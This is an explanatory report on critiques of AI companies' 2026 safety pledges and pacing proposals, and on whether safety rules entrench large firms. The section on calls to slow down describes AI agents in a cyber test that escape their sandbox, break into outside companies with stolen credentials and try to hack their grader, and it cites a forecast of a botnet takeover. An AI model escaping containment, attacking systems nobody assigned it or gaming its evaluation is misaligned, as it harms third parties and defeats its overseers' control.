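# Objections to voluntary AI safety commitments and industry-led slowdowns, from accelerationists and from safety advocates

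## What AI companies have proposed and who objects

The few companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability are usually called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Frontier developers have made public promises about safety for several years, including pledges at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Since September 2026, the heads of several of them have also said that AI should advance more slowly than it could. Two groups have objected. Accelerationists, here meaning anyone who thinks nobody should deliberately slow AI development, suspect the largest firms of protecting themselves, or fear that China will take the lead. Safety-focused critics think that advanced AI poses a grave danger and that the companies'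 measures are inadequate.

A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a company has no legal duty to make or keep. Some commitments concern practice, such as testing a model for hacking skills before release or letting outsiders inspect the company's work. A company can fully keep these commitments and still train new models as fast as its computers allow. Other commitments concern speed, such as delaying a training run for some weeks. The two kinds are easy to confuse because much of what the companies announced as a slowdown in September 2026 concerned practice.

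Proposals about the speed of AI development include pausing and pacing. A pause stops the development of more capable AI for a period or until some condition is met. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, insists on the difference in a post that Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote, adding that progress had been rapid and would stay so.

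Most talk of pacing AI development stems from worry about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, progress could become too fast for people to understand and control the results. Self-improvement is "full" when no human takes part. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that full self-improvement is not happening today, although AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) already complete some research work that would take a skilled person several days.

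### Calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, made the first widely noticed call for a slowdown. Its open letter demanded an "immediate pause" of six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science. By September, more than 30,000 people had signed, but AI companies had not paused (The Guardian, 2023). Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, said he had not expected it to stop them, since their executives were in a "race to the bottom".

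Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, he writes, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying. His argument addresses only one reason for a pause. The 2023 signatories also wanted to give society time to adapt, which did not depend on how capable the models were, and Amodei himself now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

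In July 2026 a group of AI agents attacked outside companies. OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could break into computer systems, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find the upper limit of their skill. The agents escaped the sealed test environment and got onto the internet. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and they also reached the systems of another firm, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), their purpose was to score higher on the cybersecurity test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Altman called it the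 first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Soon afterwards he told a podcast that the pace of AI development might have to slow while society hardened itself. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

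On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version carries 1,171 names, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories include Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* also lists staff of Google, Meta, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral. The signatories argue that society may need the option of buying time, because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to control them. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the United States government to support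 an international effort to develop those tools.

The request is modest. The Decoder points out that the signatories wanted only the ability to brake if needed, not a stop or a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI risk as thezvi, read the request the same way in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He strongly endorsed it and said he would go somewhat further. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested this was because Washington had just shown its power over the companies. Export controls had taken two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks, and officials' concerns had delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

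OpenAI and Anthropic also responded cautiously, and neither response included a promise to slow down. In The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Anthropic said its research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

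Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned in early September, saying that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", according to Sharma. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, credits Coxon's resignation and his post about it with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. The resignation is evidence of what an informed insider fears, but it doesn't by itself establish that the fear is correct. When Anthropic's chief executive called for caution a few days later, a former employee had already publicly accused the company of contributing to the danger.

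### The three steps of September 2026

Amodei published his essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets that nobody had assigned to them and trying to hack the system that graded their performance. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His case for pacing is less exact but depends less on that date. He argued that spending an extra year or two improving alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) before models reach critical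 capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The first of Amodei's three steps is to give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff. They would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei gave METR, which measures what AI models can do, as an example, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, with permissions close to those of the internal risk teams. According to Financial Express (2026), they could publish important findings, and the company could remove only material that is legally protected, commercially sensitive, security-sensitive or confidential to another party.

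The second part of Amodei's proposal is coordination among democracies, whose frontier developers would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. One option is a checkpoint, where a model that reaches a certain capability must meet a matching safety requirement before development continues. If a model could escape common security measures, for instance, its developer would have to show through tests and audits that it was unlikely to break out and take over other computers. Amodei also suggested limits on inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI in AI research, but conceded that companies could get around these more easily than rules about what a model can do. Because some of this coordination might breach competition law, he wants governments to grant antitrust waivers, which would let competitors make agreements that the law might otherwise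 forbid.

The third step is global coordination, which Financial Express breaks into four levels of rising difficulty:

1. a ban on particular uses, such as help with building biological weapons;
2. compulsory testing of models for serious risks before release;
3. a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement;
4. a broad agreement to restrain AI development as a whole.

Amodei thinks the last is unlikely soon, because every country would have strong reasons to cheat. The Indian Express reports that he also does not want American firms to slow down alone while Chinese laboratories are free to advance. He would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against the theft and unauthorised copying of models, and use the wider lead to allow time for safety work and later for negotiation. He thus accepts much of what national-competition hawks believe.

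Anthropic adopted only the first step on its own, and it called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The second step depends on rivals and partly on the law, and the third depends on governments, including China's. Anthropic's September promise concerned practice, in the terms set out earlier, because embedding evaluators does not itself slow training. Amodei argues that the step makes later promises about speed verifiable, which is plausible, but the step itself includes no such promise. By the end of November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. By then Anthropic had also addressed speed, with a delay of at least six weeks to its next model and a 14-day waiting period before it uses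 a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### What the other chief executives endorsed

Industry leaders' posts, collected by The Indian Express, show that they differed a good deal in what they agreed to, though headlines in September described them as agreeing with Amodei.

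Altman went furthest, writing on 12 September that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The next day he disagreed with Amodei about the law, saying that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. He said that development should go slower than it otherwise could because safeguards are costly, and that OpenAI was already conducting safety evaluations before major training runs.

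Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right" without making any commitment. He also reshared a July interview in which he proposed that competitors review one another's models before release. International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer for his data-centre capacity.

Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. He tied his support to his own July proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, backed independent auditors and "deliberate pacing". He made his support conditional on broad representation, room for open-source models, and no control by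 "a handful of entities", which is in tension with an agreement among a few leading firms.

One rival matched Anthropic's single commitment, and three others approved of the direction. None of the four endorsements included a rate of progress, a date or a model that would be delayed.

### Accelerationists and their differences

The people who raise accelerationist objections are not a unified group, and some would reject the label. The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the appeal self-serving. He argued that a slowdown benefits established firms just as competition is "coming up fast", and that alarm about dangerous AI is useful publicity before a company sells shares to the public. He also doubts that the technology now in development deserves to be called artificial general intelligence.

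David Sacks, an investor who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, took a position that would not count as accelerationist under a strict definition. His post of 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frighten them, and argued that their exposure to product-liability claims gives them a business reason to do so. He opposes the conditions they attach, which are a suspension of antitrust law, a regulatory approval process, and the policing of other companies by evaluators he regards as too close to Anthropic. He suspects regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules for their own benefit. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the public alarm was "becoming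 a panic".

Open-source advocates have a different objection. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose platform the OpenAI agents had attacked, said that a few laboratories would not solve AI safety "behind the closed doors". Yet Hugging Face asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme. Delangue wants more people to see the work, which is compatible with doing it more slowly. A dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, underlies this objection. Anthropic has warned that these models could be misused in cyberattacks and biological attacks, but it says, in a passage that Willison quotes, that it has never advocated banning them.

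Rival firms complain more directly about power. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, asked whether a few dominant Californian companies should set safety standards for the world, and called their request to bend competition rules "a cartel by any other name". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had not responded to the September essay when The Indian Express gathered the reactions, but days earlier he had accused AI laboratories of stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. Gomez competes with the firms he criticises, and a slowdown might reduce Huang's chip sales, but the companies they accuse have interests just as large, so motive alone doesn't settle who is right.

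National-competition hawks are mainly concerned about China. Trump granted that some guardrails may be necessary, but said that critics were raising scenarios that "won't happen" and argued that the United States must keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Despite the two men's shared politics, this conflicts with Sacks's advice. Sacks would be satisfied if two American companies both slowed down voluntarily, but if China kept going, this would bring about what Trump fears. Rebutting the charge of self-interest therefore doesn't address the concern about China.

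### Safety-focused critics and their differences

On the other side, some critics want stronger pacing. Mowshowitz welcomed the employees' letter but criticizes Anthropic's standards. Amodei defends the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful firm with responsible practices leads its rivals to copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate", and that to lead that race the company must also race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans. He agrees that Anthropic's example influences other firms, but does not accept Amodei's premise that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, which in his view Amodei asserts without argument.

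Others want AI development to stop entirely. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares it to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing something like 50 km/h. "You need to stop the car!" Häggström (2026) answers in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. But slowing down helps if the driver can see better at the lower speed. Amodei thinks AI developers can, because current models provide a great deal of evidence about what goes wrong. He also calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. Some advocates of a stop propose an international treaty to address the concern about authoritarian states, and accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under it.

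A third group cares most about who decides. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, the AI Safety Newsletter reported. The moratorium would last until there is scientific agreement that superintelligence can be safe and strong public support for building it. On this view, even a large and well-policed slowdown would fall short if the companies had set its terms. Gomez shares the concern about a few firms writing rules for the world and objects to a slowdown on the leaders' terms, but the moratorium's supporters would stop all the companies from building superintelligence.

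### Critics outside both camps

The Toda Peace Institute accepts Amodei's view of how great the danger is but concludes that a coalition of democracies is too narrow to govern it. It wants a United Nations process on verification and a body with wide international legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous systems. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Romero quotes, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American monopoly. This is the accelerationists' charge of self-interest applied to states, and the third step requires China's cooperation.

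*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, raises objections from both sides. It expresses the same distrust as Burry, saying that AI companies have called their products too dangerous since 2019 and noting that Anthropic's November announcement came eleven days after its shares began trading. It also makes the safety advocates' objection that nobody outside the company can tell whether the promised delay takes place.

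The table sorts the objections by what they claim, since people in different camps sometimes press the same one.

| Objection | Who presses it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules protect incumbents from smaller rivals | Burry, Sacks, Gomez, Huang | Accelerationists |
| An agreement among competitors to slow down is a cartel | Sacks, Gomez | Accelerationists |
| Companies that fear their own models can slow down without permission | Sacks | Accelerationists |
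| Slowing down costs too much, above all if China takes the lead | Trump | Accelerationists |
| Companies do not reliably act on their safety promises | Mowshowitz | Safety-focused critics |
| The proposed slowdown is far too small | Häggström, Mowshowitz | Safety-focused critics |
| Outsiders cannot check or enforce the promises | Tech Trenches; Sacks, who doubts the evaluators' independence | Both camps and neither |

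## The argument that safety rules protect the largest companies

A promise that one company makes about its own conduct costs its rivals nothing. That changes if the company asks the government to require the same of everyone, as Anthropic did with embedded evaluators. Critics say that the resulting rules protect incumbents, meaning firms already established in a market. Their argument runs as follows:

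1. Complying with safety rules has fixed costs, which are much the same whatever a firm's size.
2. Fixed costs weigh more on small firms than on large ones.
3. Large firms have the most influence over what the rules require.
4. Therefore the rules will entrench the large firms.

The fourth statement doesn't quite follow from the first three, because the argument also assumes that the rules would apply to small firms and would cost enough to keep some companies out of the market. Most of the dispute is about these two unstated premises.

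### The economic theory

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its standard form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation for themselves, and that officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A rule that raises prices may be worth millions to each of a few firms, so they will spend money and political effort to get it, while each customer loses too little to bother resisting. An industry can seek favours such as subsidies, price-fixing and control over the entry of new rivals. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had admitted no new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

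Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a more specific strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs but raises its competitors' costs more. The competitors then charge more, which pushes up the market price, and the firm profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost. A yearly audit fee, by contrast, is the same however much a firm sells, so it gives a competitor little reason to charge more per sale. It helps incumbents mainly by driving competitors out or discouraging them from entering, so evidence about entry matters more to the argument than evidence that compliance is expensive.

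The economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why such rules also attract sincere supporters. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained from these laws because their legal competitors had to close. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from startups and open-source competition. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, so he also has money at stake in the rules.

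### The charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", made the best-known version of the accusation on 14 October 2025. Replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

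Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, after Amodei defended Anthropic's approach to regulation on X. He wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor-vehicle departments that Americans associate with waiting in line. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Queues could hurt a newcomer more than an audit fee would, because an established company can keep selling its existing models when a new model is awaiting approval, while a startup may have nothing else to sell.

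Erick Erickson argues in a Townhall column that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb easily and startups cannot. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center adds in The Blaze (2026) that large firms find it easier to influence common standards. Erickson predicts that if Congress ties federal approval to model size, Anthropic will clear the threshold and startups will not. But a rule that applies only above a certain size would exempt smaller models, so his prediction holds only for startups that train very large ones. Erickson discloses that Claude wrote nearly all of the column and concluded that the evidence looked like a campaign for regulatory capture, but a chatbot's conclusion, reached at his request, is not additional evidence.

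*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, draws a historical parallel that bears on whether exempting small firms is enough to protect competition. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high. He limited his plan to firms with at least 50 employees, but that exemption did not make it good for competition. Swope's associations were meant to manage prices, which a safety audit does not do, so the parallel fits an agreement among competitors to slow down better than it fits a testing requirement.

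### A worked example

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for a yearly audit costing $20 million. A developer with revenue of $65 billion, the annual rate Bloomberg reported for Anthropic in August 2026, would spend 0.03% of its revenue on the audit. One with revenue of $600 million would spend 3.3%, and a startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. The audit price and the two smaller revenues are invented. If this were the whole law, the critics would be right about its effect on small firms.

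If the law exempts any developer with revenue below $500 million, the startup pays nothing. The $600 million developer still pays 3.3% of its revenue, and a firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million goes from owing nothing to owing about 4%. The argument then applies only to mid-sized developers, which have outgrown the exemption but earn a tiny fraction of what the leaders earn, and to smaller firms that expect to pass the threshold soon.

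Revenue may also be a poor measure of what a young AI company can afford, since many live on investors' money for years. If the $600 million developer spends $2 billion a year on AI, the $20 million audit adds 1% to that, which is unlikely to make its investors withdraw. They might withdraw if a regulator could delay the company's only product for a year, so the audit fee alone understates what strict regulation could cost a newcomer.

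### Size thresholds in frontier laws

Most American laws and bills on frontier AI contain exemptions of this kind. These measures usually apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing, measured in arithmetic operations, and also set a threshold for the developer's revenue or spending. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) says that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption. Smaller developers whose models exceed the law's computing limit still have some lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) notes that New York's RAISE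 Act has the same revenue threshold.

Several proposals set different thresholds. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal regulation that counts either revenue or research spending. Its July 2025 proposal had a lower revenue cutoff, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026 use other tests: the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and a bill on emergency shutdowns described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The table applies each test to a hypothetical startup that trains a model above the computing limit, earns $150 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI.

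| Rule | Size test | Do the main duties apply to the startup? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (law) | Yearly revenue above $500 million | No |
| RAISE Act, New York (law) | Yearly revenue of $500 million or more | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Training cost above $100 million, and at least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | No |
| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 (proposal) | Yearly AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion | No |
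| Anthropic's framework of July 2025 (proposal) | Yearly revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act is the critics' strongest example. Its lower tier begins at an average revenue of less than $17 million a year, and developers in that tier must pay for an annual independent audit. For a developer at the bottom of the tier, the hypothetical $20 million audit would exceed a year's revenue. But that developer must also have spent an average of $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would be 6% of that. Heavier duties, including assessments by licensed organisations, begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years. The sponsors present the tiers as a protection for smaller firms.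 "Not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," said Representative Scott Franklin in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so extending the duties to smaller companies would require a new law.

Anthropic's framework would cover a company with almost no revenue if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. When asked about the $500 million revenue threshold, Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold." WIRED replied that a handful of promising startups arguably could, now that building a competitive frontier model takes billions of dollars in capital. These few companies matter more to competition at the frontier than thousands of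 smaller ones, because they are the most likely to challenge the leaders.

Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's framework suggests adding a test based on what a model can do, because the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act already defines frontier models by capability, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A capability test makes sense if the purpose is to prevent harm, since a model that is cheap to train can still be dangerous. But it gives small developers less certainty than a revenue test, and over time it would cover more of them. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of its developer's revenue.

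Frazier reports that startups dispute whether revenue exemptions free them from extra compliance burdens. An exempt firm could still incur costs if customers such as banks or hospitals refuse to buy from developers without the audits that larger rivals have. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by Andreessen's firm a16z, claims that many state AI bills increase the burden even on small developers with no ties to the state. This claim covers many kinds of AI law and comes from an investor in the firms concerned, and it doesn't show that SB 53 or the RAISE Act has kept a developer out of the market.

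### Who lobbied for the rules

Large developers help write the rules. In 2024 Anthropic influenced revisions to SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and then gave the bill guarded support, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Khan (2026) reports in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation in June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. By October Anthropic was quietly showing lawmakers its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

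The largest AI companies have not all wanted the same rules. Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly back SB 53, California's AI safety bill, The Decoder reported. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded two business groups against the bill and three more that would oppose it unless legislators amended it. While the bill was pending, OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged the governor, in a letter that did not name SB 53, not to approve regulations that might push startups out of California. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage", according to *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophes, and Anthropic opposed it, Fortune (2026) reported. In Massachusetts, OpenAI endorsed a milder safety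 bill than the one Anthropic had backed.

Fixed costs do not explain this pattern, since they would have given Google more reason than Anthropic to support SB 53. In October 2025 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. A $20 million audit would have cost Anthropic about 0.3% of its revenue and Alphabet 0.006%.

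Salop and Scheffman's theory that companies can gain by raising their rivals' costs fits better. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices it and many other frontier developers already followed. A company that already does what a law requires pays little extra, while a competitor that does not must catch up. But a company that sincerely believed in a practice would also adopt it and then recommend it to others, so the lobbying record does not show whether a company supports a rule out of conviction or to gain an advantage.

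Large companies' influence can also weaken rules. The California committee's list of changes to SB 53 includes a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft federal bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Safety-focused critics worry about this kind of capture. It conflicts with the accelerationists' version, because rules too mild to burden the leading companies are unlikely to keep many newcomers out.

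Exempting small firms spares them compliance costs, but it can also exclude them from their larger competitors' discussions of the rules. Some proposals would set up a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an equivalent for frontier AI might begin with a handful. Large companies could dominate a body with so few members more easily than one with thousands.

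### Whether the rules would catch open-weight models

Sacks also argues that scrutiny of open-weight models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that in August he warned that voluntary standards could later become compulsory, calling the idea a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI". This warning applies the argument directly to voluntary commitments, as a first step towards law.

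Delangue makes a related argument for competition instead of consolidation in *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). His company signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter arguing that open weights lower costs, keep customers from being locked in to one provider, and create competition among developers, chipmakers and cloud services.

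No revenue exemption solves the problem that open-weight developers cannot monitor every user of a published model or take it back, because anyone can copy it. Anthropic's framework would let an agency, in extreme cases, require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. An open-weight developer could not comply, since it cannot cut off users by closing their accounts, as the provider of a closed model can. The FRONTIER Act gives the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that may call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Neither text bans open models, but both could make publishing a powerful one legally riskier than selling access to it.

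Whether this would happen depends on what the law covers. A startup that adapts a downloaded model would rarely spend enough to reach the FRONTIER Act's tiers, but Meta would. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the Trump administration's voluntary framework for testing models exempted open-weight ones in early August 2026, though officials were considering including them. American rules would have less effect on Chinese developers, which publish many of the leading open models. They could ignore an American audit requirement unless the United States also stopped its own companies from using their models.

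Amodei rejects such a ban. In his July statement for Anthropic, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and asked instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He conceded that banning the use of Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this "has never been my goal". The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, considers a capability threshold with an exemption for smaller developers the right structure. Applying the same test to all models could still favor closed ones. If testers accept usage monitoring as a safeguard, a closed model could pass where an open model of the same capability fails. That might be justified, since the open model would be harder to control, but it would also help the companies that sell closed models.

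A company's commercial interest does not always predict which side it takes. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to closed models, joined the letter soon after its publication, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

### Evidence from other industries

Studies of other industries show that regulation can reduce market entry. The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law led about a third of them to leave and that the entry of new apps fell by half. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, studied the firms that supply websites with advertising and measurement tools.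 Websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% in the week after the law took effect, and they dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, so the market became more concentrated. Most of this change had faded by the end of 2018, though not in advertising.

The GDPR applies to small firms as well as large ones, with few concessions. It resembles the hypothetical audit before the exemption was added, so its effects are a poor guide to those of SB 53. Research on French labour law is more useful for understanding thresholds. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, found that many French firms stay just below 50 employees, the size at which extra duties begin. An AI developer near $500 million in revenue might hold back its growth in the same way. That seems less likely when revenue is growing several-fold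 a year, because the delay would cost far more than the audit.

Broader evidence gives the critics less support. In *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018), Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok examined whether new business had fallen more in industries with more federal regulation, and concluded that regulation could not explain the decline. An average across industries can hide large effects in a few of them, but the study is evidence against assuming that rules normally entrench large companies.

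Erickson's own example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, shows the difference between economic and safety regulation. The board controlled fares and kept new airlines out by refusing them licences when it decided the market did not need another competitor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for safety. After Congress removed the board's economic controls in 1978, many new airlines started flying even though the FAA's safety rules remained. None of the AI laws and bills above gives officials the power to decide whether the market needs another competitor, although a safety agency that could block models might use its authority in a similar way if its legal grounds for blocking them were vague.

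### The companies' replies

Clark called Sacks's original accusation "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. His response addressed the charge of political hostility but not the effect of the rules on competitors. Amodei addressed that effect in a statement a week later. He cited the $500 million exemption and also said that Anthropic has tens of thousands of startups as customers and would gain nothing by damaging them. But most of those startups build products on Claude, while the capture argument concerns firms that train rival models. Anthropic could profit if those firms failed, without losing any customers.

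In August 2026 Amodei went further and said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", Kahn reports. Pacing could do this if the leaders had to stop at a checkpoint while the other companies continued and caught up. But those companies must eventually pass the same checkpoint, with less money and fewer staff than the leaders had. Amodei also said that the cost of computing tends to concentrate economic power in AI anyway. That weakens the claim that regulation is the main barrier to entry, although a further obstacle does more harm in an industry that is already hard to enter.

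The reply that SB 53 exempts small firms is also less relevant now, because Anthropic wants much more than SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. He admits that fixed safety requirements can go wrong, and that the ones that matter little in Anthropic's own voluntary policy could take up 95% of the compliance effort. A large company can survive that much wasted effort more easily than a small one. Amodei's framework tries to limit the damage through judicial review and equal treatment of models with equal capabilities, but it leaves open how long a review would take, and Sacks's complaint about queues depends on that.

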